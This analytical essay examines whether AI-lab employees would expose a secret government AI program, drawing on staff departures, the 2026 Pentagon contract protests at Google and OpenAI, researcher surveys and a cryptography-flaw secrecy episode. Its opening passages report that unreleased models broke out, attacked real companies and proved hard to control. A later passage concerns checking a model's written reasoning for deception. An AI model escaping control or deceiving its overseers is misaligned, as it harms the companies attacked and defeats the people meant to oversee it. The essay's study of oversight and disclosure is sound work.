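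OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company is quoted as disputing the sources' description of the models.

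These accounts probably broke confidentiality, because they included results of internal tests. But the sources gave only an outline, and some of them were outside the two companies. Part of the outline was already public, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the summer's break-outs themselves and had used unreleased models to solve famous mathematical problems. The sources added their own assessment that the problem was getting out of hand.

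If a company kept its best models internal, its staff would become more important as witnesses. Customers and outside researchers can examine a released model, but only employees and a few approved testers can examine an unreleased one. A secret national program would likewise depend on its staff staying silent. In this case more than two dozen people talked, though none of them was admitting to a crime against the state.

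### Ten cases compared

| Who, and when they left or spoke | Stated concern | What they revealed, and to whom | What they apparently held back | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI had lost its focus on safety | His team lacked resources; to the public | Technical details | His job |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | A reckless race to build general AI | A suspected release without proper testing; to the press | Technical details | His job; he risked most of his family's wealth but kept it |
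| William Saunders, 2024 | OpenAI would not make responsible decisions alone | Engineers could have stolen GPT-4; to the Senate | How they could have done it | His job |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | Theft by foreign spies | A planning document; to three outside researchers | Sensitive passages, by his account | Dismissal |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | No lab was ready for highly capable AI | His judgment; to the public | Technical details | His job |
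| Todor Markov and 11 other former staff, April 2025 | OpenAI was abandoning its founding promises | How managers had used the charter; to a court | Technical details | None reported |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | A race to superintelligence | What colleagues believed about the risk; to the public | Technical details | His job |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Too little care before launches | His view of the company's culture; to the public | Technical details | His job |
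| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, October 2026 | Corporate interests came before safety | Unknown; allegedly to an outside safety organization | Unknown | Dismissal |
| Anonymous sources, November 2026 | Executives might choose profit over safety | Unreleased models had been hard to control; to the press | Names, detailed results, methods | None reported |

Five of the ten cases consist of opinions about risk or descriptions of how a company is run. Three include a specific fact about a product or system: Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing, Saunders's account of weak security and the anonymous descriptions of unreleased models. In the other two, OpenAI fired people it accused of passing confidential material to outsiders. The alleged recipients were researchers or a safety organization, who could understand the material and would probably not publish it. Nobody in the table is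 known to have published a training method or a model's files.

The table overrepresents people who gave their names. An engineer who shows a reporter an internal message and goes back to work is not listed, although press coverage of OpenAI depends heavily on such engineers. Counting people who left therefore understates how much information gets out. It may also make the typical objector look more cautious than she is, since someone who plans to reveal a secret has good reason not to resign publicly first.

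### Would they say more if the danger were concrete?

The cases fit two different predictions about a secret program. One is that people who fear AI would reveal facts if they had something definite to report. In 2024 the danger they feared was still years away, and building more powerful models was legal. A leaked file would have shown that OpenAI was moving fast, which everybody knew. A hidden training run that violated a treaty would be much more clearly wrong, and one document or address could prove it.

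On this view, the employees who left kept quiet about technical details out of concern for safety, not timidity. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone does not want more people to know how to build it. Consistent with this view, Saunders told senators that a weakness existed but withheld the details.

The other prediction is that workers would resign instead of disclosing. A worker who quits and publishes her reasons may feel that she has done her part. She also stops being a potential witness, as Robinson did when he gave up overseeing OpenAI's safety reports.

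The behavior of those who stay can also support this prediction. Hubinger thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and he continued to work at a company that builds it. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Someone who accepts that reasoning about rival companies could also apply it to rival countries. But Hubinger didn't need to leak his opinion, because he could publish it on X, and by September 2026 his chief executive was calling for a slower pace. His example shows that a frightened person may stay in the job, but it doesn't show whether he would keep a dangerous secret.

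The events of 2026 are the best available evidence for choosing between these predictions. After models attacked real companies, current employees began to speak under their own names, and anonymous sources described what went wrong in internal tests. People said more as the danger became more concrete, which modestly favors the first prediction. But speaking had also become less risky, because executives were issuing similar warnings and a reporter's sources could hide among two dozen others. It is impossible to tell how much greater fear and lower risk each contributed to the change.

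The dismissals at OpenAI are a rough test of the effect of punishment. The three researchers warned that colleagues would become afraid to speak, and CBS News covered OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Less than eight weeks later, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic were describing unreleased models to Axios, so the firings evidently did not stop people from talking to the press. They may still have made workers less willing to take a concern to an outside safety group in their own names. A treaty inspector would prefer to receive concerns that way, because an anonymous remark to a reporter is much harder to check.

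## Protest when the work is classified: the 2026 Pentagon contracts

In 2026 Google was negotiating to supply its Gemini models to the Pentagon for classified work. Very few of its employees would ever have permission to find out what the models did there, whereas the safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had seen the models that frightened them. Of all the protests by AI workers, the one at Google comes closest to the conditions inside a secret national program. But the press covered the negotiations for two months before Google signed, and staff in a secret program would get no such warning.

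### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The negotiations became news because of Anthropic. Its contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these "red lines" with permission for "all lawful use". According to Turner, a Pentagon memo of January 9 gave every AI contractor 180 days to accept such terms. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products endanger the armed forces.

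"All lawful use" is a weak limit because the government would be judging the legality of its own acts. Turner warned colleagues at Google DeepMind that Congress had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind, so a good deal of mass surveillance by AI might be legal. He also pointed out that the Pentagon had called it legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela, most of whom he thought were probably fishermen.

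Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the threat. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon ordered the armed forces and all defense contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth at first claimed that contractors had to give up Claude even in their civilian business, which could have driven away many of Anthropic's largest customers, but he backed down.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits over the designation and was still fighting it in early May. By the time Turner published his account in July, a federal judge had called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, and Anthropic was not one of them.

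Anthropic's staff had little reason to protest, since their employer had taken the position protesters elsewhere wanted. The pressure moved to Google and OpenAI, whose employees now knew what terms the Pentagon wanted and what it did to a company that refused them.

### Appeals before the deadline

The day before Anthropic's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. It said the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The signatures were meant to make that known. The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified each signer's employer but let signers hide their names from the public.

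More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by Thursday evening, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The total had passed 450, with almost 400 from Google, when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. It eventually came close to 1,000.

About half of those 450 signers withheld their names, even though they were revealing no secrets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that Friday that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, but most of the signers worked for Google, whose leaders had made no such promise. If half the people who feel strongly enough to sign a fairly mild letter want anonymity, a treaty inspector should expect most informants to want it too.

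OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. The company said the agreement protected both red lines, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Google was still negotiating, so its employees had more time.

Turner used some of it to organize a petition inside Google DeepMind and Google's research division. He understood that the company frowned on organizing in its large discussion channels, so he posted a message there in support of Anthropic and wrote privately to the more than 125 colleagues who reacted with a heart. About 250 people signed the petition within a day or two. They asked Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the red lines.

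Turner had marked the petition as not public, and he avoided all contact with reporters throughout his campaign, even off the record. The *New York Times* quoted from it anyway. Somebody who had seen it evidently thought publicity would help, or didn't mind breaking a colleague's confidence. So even a carefully run internal protest of 250 people leaked, but the document contained opinions, and nobody would go to prison for sharing it.

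In March, employees of rival companies also supported Anthropic in court. The nonprofit Protect Democracy organized an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, for AI professionals who considered Anthropic's concerns legitimate. Researchers from OpenAI and 18 people from Google DeepMind signed it. Turner recruited eight of the 18, including Dean, who broke with his company's silence by signing. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name, as Microsoft did, but Google never filed one.

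According to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018 after staff protests, and the signatures on the brief added to their concern that it might back out again. A protest can therefore make a government doubt a supplier even when it doesn't change the supplier's decision. It can also give the government a reason to choose suppliers and people who have never protested.

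### The argument against all classified work

In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter that went further than the earlier appeals, asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

The signers reasoned that a promise about how the Pentagon would use Gemini means little if nobody at Google can check it. On a classified network, harmful uses could occur without employees knowing or being able to stop them. They therefore saw refusing all classified work as the "only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with such harms.

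Nine engineers refused to build an air gap for Google's cloud in 2018. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that in May 2025 Google announced that it was authorized to run its air-gapped cloud at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon security tier for secret data. Customers could use Gemini at that level and at the top secret tier.

Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that it could send requests to the model but would not receive the model itself. An ordinary customer's requests pass through Google's computers, where the company can scan them for abuse. Turner thinks secret work is handled differently, and guesses that Google delivers servers to a secure military data center, where they answer requests without sending anything back to Google. If so, Google could not see a request to pick a target,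 and its engineers could not look for signs that the model was misbehaving. Turner doubts that the military would have people trained to check the model's written reasoning for deception.

The letter's argument would also rule out harmless classified work, such as planning deliveries of spare parts. In the surveys, researchers mildly favored helping the military with logistics. Turner signed the letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. He had already written a 25-page framework that would allow some classified work. Under it, Google would refuse to supply AI for weapons that attack without appropriate human control, or for profiling people in bulk. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memos justifying each intended use. A neutral auditor whom both sides accepted would check compliance, and a review body would report to Google's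 AI staff once a year on any cases where executives had overruled it.

This arrangement would let a company keep some control without revealing secrets to all its employees. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused it, but says that Google could then have turned down the contract. A treaty would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since auditors would need access to the sites a cheating government would most want to hide.

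Few people signed these appeals compared with the size of the companies' workforces. Axios put the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000. The lower end of each OpenAI range below is based on 10,000 employees, and the upper end on about 4,500, the figure Business Chief reported.

| Appeal | Signers | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Joint letter, February 26, Google staff | 160 | 0.08% |
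| Joint letter, February 26, OpenAI staff | 40 | 0.4–0.9% |
| Joint letter at 450 signatures, Google staff | Almost 400 | 0.2% |
| Joint letter at 450 signatures, OpenAI staff | More than 50 | 0.5–1.1% |
| Letter against classified work, late April | 600 | 0.3% |
| Letter against classified work, later count | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Maven letter of April 2018, signatures by early June, for comparison | 4,000 | 4.7% |

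The percentages for Google understate support among the people who build Gemini, because most of Alphabet's employees do other work. Support was stronger inside Google DeepMind. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked Google to drop its military contracts, TIME reported.

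### What Google signed

News of Google's classified deal broke at about the same time as news of the April letter. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. through a group on the messaging app Signal, and says that Google never announced it internally. The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Press reports that Turner quotes describe three other terms:

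- Google must help to adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Both sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise and control.
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

Turner, a researcher, interprets "should not" in the contract extract as a non-binding statement of intent, though a court that saw the whole contract might read it differently. Google probably could not enforce even a strict ban without learning what the Pentagon was doing. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns.

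A contract this broad also leaves employees without a particular project to oppose. In February, before signing it, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been successful. The official explanation was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Reviewers could object to the drones because there was a written description of them. Under the new contract, the Pentagon could use Gemini in a similar system without asking Google to approve the project.

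On May 1 the Pentagon named Google as one of its eight suppliers for classified networks. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune. A Google employee who wanted to work on advanced AI without serving the armed forces had few large companies left to join.

Because the work would be classified, nearly all the collective protest in 2026 came before Google signed. The Maven letter had come months after Google signed that contract, when the company could still let it lapse. In 2026, the signing was probably the last time employees would know as much as their managers about what they were objecting to. Afterward, the uses of Gemini would be secret, and a campaign against them would have no news to draw on.

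That was possible only because the Pentagon had made its demands of Anthropic publicly. A government planning to break a treaty would try to keep workers from learning about the work in advance, so they might have no chance to object before it began.

### The people who left

After Google signed, people began to leave. The table lists five people who resigned in 2026 and publicly linked their decision to military work, including one who left OpenAI over its own deal.

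| Person and job | Departure | Stated objection | What the person made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski, head of hardware and robotics at OpenAI | March | OpenAI rushed into its deal without defining the limits | Her opinion of the deal |
| Alex Turner, research scientist at Google DeepMind | June 9 | The contract had no binding limits | His own lobbying and how senior people responded |
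| René Mayrhofer, director of Android platform security at Google | Resigned in June, with notice until August | Management had "lost its moral compass" | His opinion of management |
| Andreas Kirsch, researcher at Google DeepMind | October | Google had no meaningful oversight of military uses | His opinion of the oversight |
| Sofia Liguori, research engineer at Google DeepMind | October 20 | Contracts with the American and Israeli governments | How managers treated her objections, and warnings about an Israeli contract |

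Kalinowski did not oppose defense work. She wrote in her announcement, quoted in Landymore's *Open Season*, that AI "has an important role in national security", but that surveillance without a judge's oversight and killing without human authorization deserved more deliberation. She also expressed deep respect for Altman and his team, according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*. Someone with her views might well join a government project if they found its limits satisfactory.

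Mayrhofer called his decision "unavoidable", according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). As of July, he was the only other person Turner knew of who had left over the deal. The BBC reported in October that more staff had left or were preparing to leave, but EconoTimes noted that it gave no total. Jeff Dean also left Google that summer. Turner thinks that by leaving, Dean honored the pledge he signed in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, but says no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon contract.

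Four people are known to have resigned in 2026 from a company of nearly 200,000, or one in 50,000, compared with about one in 7,000 over Maven. Relative to the number of people who signed letters, the two resignation rates are similar. About 12 people resigned over Maven, where 4,000 signed, or one for every 330 signatures. Four resigned in 2026, when about 1,000 signed, or one for every 250. With such small numbers, the similarity could easily be chance, and including the unnamed people the BBC reported as leaving would raise the 2026 rate. The rates still give a rough idea of how few people who sign a letter go on to leave.

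Turner's account is the fullest record of what an objector tried before resigning. In January, after federal agents had shot two people dead, he started by emailing three chief executives within Google about its sales to the immigration authorities. None replied. He concluded that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but would find it very hard to do without Dean. Several senior employees signaled that they would take a stand if Dean did. Over lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean lead the proposed review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

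Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he would have expected such a threat to produce at least one binding limit in the contract. Whether or not he is right, several influential senior employees had told him they would act if somebody else went first, and nobody visibly did. People in a secret program could get stuck the same way, and would find it much harder to learn that others were also waiting.

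Managers kept telling Turner that Google would not sign. He wrote a memo explaining why it probably would, citing its dependence on government contracts and its antitrust troubles, but failed to persuade them. Hassabis passed Turner's framework to two senior policy staff for evaluation, but Turner never received their verdict. When Google signed the deal, he found he could not do any more work. He did not join another AI company and was unemployed when he published his account.

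Turner says he was frightened at times, and he suspects that fear of the Trump administration kept more prominent people quiet. He says the AI scientist Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, criticized the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic from a conference stage, but that Russell's organization then dropped a promised poll of its members and issued no statement. Russell had no job at Google to lose. Turner had only a partial view of other people's reasons, but if he is right, a government can discourage people from speaking even when no employer or secrecy law restrains them.

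### A ban on criticism for life

Liguori objected from inside Google for more than a year. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. A senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" because its rules forbade aggressive language. She also signed the April letter and, while still an employee, told Bloomberg under her own name that Google responded to staff concerns by asking them to trust its leaders.

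She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different". Her employment contract contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI presented its agreement to departing employees in 2024, whereas many DeepMind employees had signed theirs as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). The agreement forbade criticism in general, so it could cover opinions and public facts as well as secrets.

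Liguori broke it. Kirsch, who had also just resigned, wrote the next day that these clauses made staff scared to discuss AI safety and military uses. Colleagues checked their own contracts, and dozens discussed the matter internally. One colleague told the *Washington Post* that even if a court would not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticized it after leaving. Google also removed the restriction from new contracts, but existing staff were still asking for changes to theirs, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). In about two weeks, one engineer had helped win a concession that nobody had obtained before, which fits her view that people misjudge "the real boundaries" on what they can say.

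The concession lets former employees criticize Google but does not promise current employees the same freedom. An employee with doubts about a classified project therefore has one more reason to leave.

Some staff were trying to make it safer to stay. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind's UK employees voted in early May to unionize over the military contracts. If they succeeded, theirs would be the first union at a frontier lab. A union might protect members who refused military work, and could show them how many colleagues shared their objections. But it could not give them security clearances, so it would not help them find out what the Pentagon was doing with Gemini.

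Neither Turner nor Liguori revealed a state secret. Turner did not quote anyone's private words without permission, and he cut material that would have strengthened his case. Liguori's most specific claim, in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), is that employees and an outside consultancy warned Google that Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations and recommended withholding AI tools. That is a serious charge, but the contract had been public since 2021.

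### What silence about classified use can prove

The five people who resigned are the best-known objectors, but in the statements reported by the press, none of them describes a specific use of an AI model on the classified networks. Someone else may have disclosed one, and a soldier, an official or a contractor would be a more likely source than a Google engineer.

The five probably had nothing secret to disclose, since none is known to have worked on the classified systems. Liguori worked on electrical grids and Mayrhofer on phone security. Even the head of a company may not know much about how its technology is used. Turner wrote in July that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

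Silence from employees therefore has several possible explanations. The Pentagon may have done nothing that would shock them. It may have done something that no employee could see. A few cleared employees may have seen it and approved, or disapproved and kept quiet. One may have reported it to an inspector general, which the public might never hear about. Google signed only in April 2026, and whistleblowers often take years to come forward.

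How much employees' silence should reassure an observer depends on how many of them would know about a misuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the Pentagon has used Gemini in a way that would appall Google's staff, and that each employee who knew would have a 5% chance of telling the public, independently of the others. If two employees knew, there would be a 90% chance that both kept quiet, so silence should lower the observer's estimate only to about 47%. If 20 knew, the chance that all kept quiet would be 36%, and the estimate should fall to about 26%. If no employee could know, silence should not change the estimate.

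The episode also does not show that AI workers keep military secrets faithfully, because hardly any of those who protested had military secrets to keep. Company employees with clearances who support these systems could provide better evidence, but there is no public count of them or record of their views.

Most of the information that did come out was about contracts. Reporters obtained the main terms of Google's deal almost as soon as it was made. Breese recounts that in October 2025, leaked documents about Nimbus showed that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to alert Israel if a court or police force in another country ordered them to hand over Israeli data. The leakers need not have been company staff, since officials and lawyers on both sides also handle such documents. Contracts leak more readily than details of how the AI is used, possibly because a deal passes through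 negotiators, lawyers, managers and accountants in at least two organizations, while only one person may see a request typed into an isolated computer.

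## Loyalty to country and fear of rivals

The Google and OpenAI employees who protested in 2026 opposed a company's decision to serve a government. An American who exposed a secret American program would be acting against the government itself and might be helping a rival state. Whether AI workers willing to oppose an employer would also expose such a program depends partly on what they think of their armed forces, international bodies and China.

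### Whom researchers trust

In their 2019 survey of conference authors, Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. They also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 problems carefully over the next ten years. Both questions used a scale from 0 to 3. A 2018 survey had asked 2,000 American adults similar questions.

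| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Importance of managing the risks of US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The researchers' rating of the US military comes only from those who worked in the United States. Their average rating was below 1, which stood for "not too much trust". The public rated the military among the most trustworthy institutions on the list.

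Company staff gave similar answers a year later. Only a minority of the people Aiken and colleagues surveyed trusted the US government or the US military to develop AI in the public interest, and both ranked below the European Union and intergovernmental organizations. One respondent objected that the Pentagon's purpose rests on the premise that "our nations are separate, unequal". Someone with that view might not see talking to a foreign inspector as a betrayal.

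These results are the best survey evidence that objections could extend to the state, but they fall well short of showing that those objections would. The UN scored a little under "a fair amount of trust", and trusting it to guide AI is very different from giving it a state secret. Researchers gave their highest ratings, above 2.0, to scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations. A treaty body that resembled a research organization might therefore attract more informants than one that resembled the Security Council.

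AI workers can also distrust the armed forces and still trust their country. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers trusted the government of the country where they worked more than its military. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, 31% said the US government could be trusted to do what is right most or all of the time, a higher share than among Americans overall. If a civilian agency ran a secret program, distrust of the military might matter very little.

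Aiken and colleagues also asked who should be responsible for limiting the harm from new AI technologies. Nearly all of the 62 people who answered named national governments, and they ranked individual researchers as least responsible. An engineer with that view could feel betrayed by a government that built something dangerous in secret, or decide that stopping it was somebody else's job.

### What they think of rivals

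US-China competition received the lowest rating of the 13, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have thought the risks were real and doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help. The question also measured concern about the competition, and a person can have little concern about it without sympathizing with Beijing. Someone who sees little danger in a race has less reason to value an agreement that ends it or to go to prison for one.

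RAND asked more directly about threats in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. More than 75% of its respondents saw China and Russia as serious threats, and nearly 90% thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its allies. An engineer can evidently think poorly of military leaders and still support using force to defend the country.

When Aiken and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to work on a Pentagon AI project, those who already felt positive about such work were more likely to choose an increased threat from foreign adversaries. Of the 53 who felt positive, 40% chose it, compared with three of the 33 who felt negative (9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%).

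That result suggests that most objectors would keep objecting even if relations with China got worse. But a government would recruit from the people who feel positive, and many of them would become keener. The question was about willingness to take a job, so the result is only indirect evidence about willingness to keep a secret.

People can also be patriotic and dislike the Pentagon. Just under half of the respondents who answered a question about which benefits of Pentagon work they found personally compelling chose civic duty. It was the only benefit on the list that supporters and critics of such work did not choose at significantly different rates, although only 17 critics answered. None of the critics chose advancing the Pentagon's mission. Some of them seem to feel a duty to their country but doubt that working for the Pentagon is the right way to fulfill it.

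Nobody has published a survey of current frontier lab staff's views on China, so the recent evidence consists of individual statements. Demis Hassabis, for example, cited global competition when Google dropped its promises about weapons. Turner thinks Google could help Western democracies "beat China" without accepting the Pentagon's terms, and Caitlin Kalinowski's objection to OpenAI's deal was also about its terms. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, treated the race itself as the danger.

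For a secret program, that last difference matters more than attitudes to the Pentagon. People who accept Turner's argument could support a government project with proper limits, but people who fear the race itself could not, even if a rival were cheating, because in their view a second secret program would only add to the danger.

### What a technologist owes a democracy

Several executives have argued that technologists have a duty to support a democracy's armed forces. Aiken and colleagues quote Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, who wrote in 2020 that those who ask others to risk their lives have "a duty to give them what they need to do their job". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, warned that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the practical argument that a company working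 with the military could join the debate about using new technology responsibly.

All three men had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. Engineers are protected by people who risk their lives to do it. In a democracy, voters and their representatives decide when to use force, and a few thousand well-paid specialists have no mandate to overrule them. If the specialists refuse, states whose engineers are less free to refuse gain the advantage.

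The argument is even stronger against disclosure. If a worker declines a project, the government can hire somebody else, but if she reveals a secret, she makes an irreversible decision for the whole country. She may also know only a small part of the story, while her superiors might know that the other side broke the agreement first. And if all cleared staff followed their own consciences, the state could not keep even the secrets that protect everyone.

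Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who later endorsed the right to warn letter, has said he is "very firmly against" military uses of AI and worries that military organizations "put duty before morality". On this view, people have a duty to the government but should put morality first. Few people with security clearances are likely to find that persuasive.

A better reply for them is to dispute where the duty lies. American officials and federal employees swear to support and defend the Constitution, which makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land". If two-thirds of the Senate had approved a treaty against building superintelligence and a president then secretly broke it, the people hiding the breach would be the ones overruling the country's elected representatives. Karp's side assumes that democratic institutions should decide, and here they would already have decided against building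 it.

The reply has limits. Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute, presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, and international law allows a state to suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously broken, if it gives notice. But the first two are normally public acts and the third requires notice, so a secret program would bypass all three, even if it answered secret cheating by the other side. The case for disclosure would be weaker if the agreement was only a political promise that no legislature had approved.

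Loyalty to the Constitution most naturally supports telling Congress or an inspector general, and it does not justify going to a rival's embassy. Telling international inspectors is easier to defend if the treaty invites such reports, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, because the worker would be using a channel that her own country had accepted.

The two positions come closest to clashing directly over what the worker believes about the rival. If she thinks China is honoring the agreement, she will see her government as breaking its word, but if she thinks China is cheating, she may see silence as self-defense. She would usually have no way to check, because the intelligence would be classified, and managers who wanted her silence would have a strong incentive to tell her that China had cheated first.

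### The encryption flaws of 2026

The closest recent case of AI workers holding a secret that mattered to national security became public in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

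People in every country depend on that cryptography, but the companies treated Washington as the natural place to take the problem. Rivals were part of their reasoning. "American labs are not the only research labs," they wrote, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The government encouraged this cooperation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the companies had to act "in the best interest of the American people and the world" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). He said they had committed to this in the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies had signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The interests of Americans and of everyone else largely coincided in the encryption case, but they might not if the United States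 were breaking a treaty.

How long the secret lasted depends on whether it is dated from the companies' private talks with the government or from the discovery of a specific flaw. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the talks had been under way since the summer. In them, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The flaw seems to have been found later. TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞* relays a *New York Times* report of December 7, in which people familiar with the matter said that Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November. Elliptic-curve cryptography is widely used and helps to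 secure Bitcoin, bank transactions and some messaging services.

If both accounts are right, insiders knew about the flaw for one to two months before the NSA's public warning on December 2. The talks about faster progress had begun roughly two to five months before late November, when rumors of a dangerous discovery were circulating publicly.

Those rumors show that the silence was incomplete. On November 27 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard "endless rumors" of breaks that would cause imminent danger if real, but had no specific information about them (Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*). Axios covered the same rumors a day later (Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reported that employees had been posting vague hints on social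 media and that researchers claimed to have seen findings.

Some of the hints probably concerned a different discovery. Anthropic was about to publish a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the newer encryption standards, and had briefed many cryptographers in advance. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the paper's title, a code that would let him prove later that he had known the title without revealing it at the time. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones. Hoskinson exposed no wrongdoing and apparently wanted to show that he was in the know, which is a common motive for leaks and has nothing to do with conscience.

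On December 7, the *New York Times* sources named the type of cryptography and the months of discovery, both of which the companies had declined to reveal. The sources could have been employees, officials or outsiders who had been part of the discussions. None of these reports describes how the attack works.

The existence of a secret leaked first, as a rumor, and its subject followed within days of the official statement. A treaty inspector could use such information, but in late November the true rumor was circulating alongside talk that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous computer science problem that also bears on encryption. An inspector would have found it hard to know which story to pursue.

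The episode shows that people at AI companies can keep the details of a dangerous discovery secret for a month or two when they have good reasons. Publishing the flaw could have helped thieves and hostile states. The companies and the government agreed on secrecy, a public warning was coming, and nobody was hiding a crime. The number of people who knew is also unknown. The episode therefore can't be used to estimate how many would have stayed quiet if their government had been breaking a treaty.

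VandeHei also describes something closer to a hidden government program. The administration asked the labs to pause their work on breaking encryption, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, though it is unclear whether every lab complied. The NSA has been examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Some lab employees must have known about these interventions, but the public apparently did not until VandeHei's article. The interventions slowed AI down, so workers who were frightened of superintelligence would probably have supported them and had little reason to expose them.

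### Researchers from other countries

Many researchers at American labs were born abroad. Those who are not American citizens would not be acting against their own country if they exposed an American program. A Canadian who reported a hidden training run in Nevada would be breaking the trust of her host country, but if Canada had joined the agreement, she would also be helping her own government enforce it.

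Zhang and colleagues broke down some answers by where people took their first degree, a rough guide to nationality. Those who studied in China rated the importance of managing US-China competition at 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those who studied in the United States and 1.59 for those who studied in Europe. The difference between those who studied in China and those who studied in the United States was not statistically significant.

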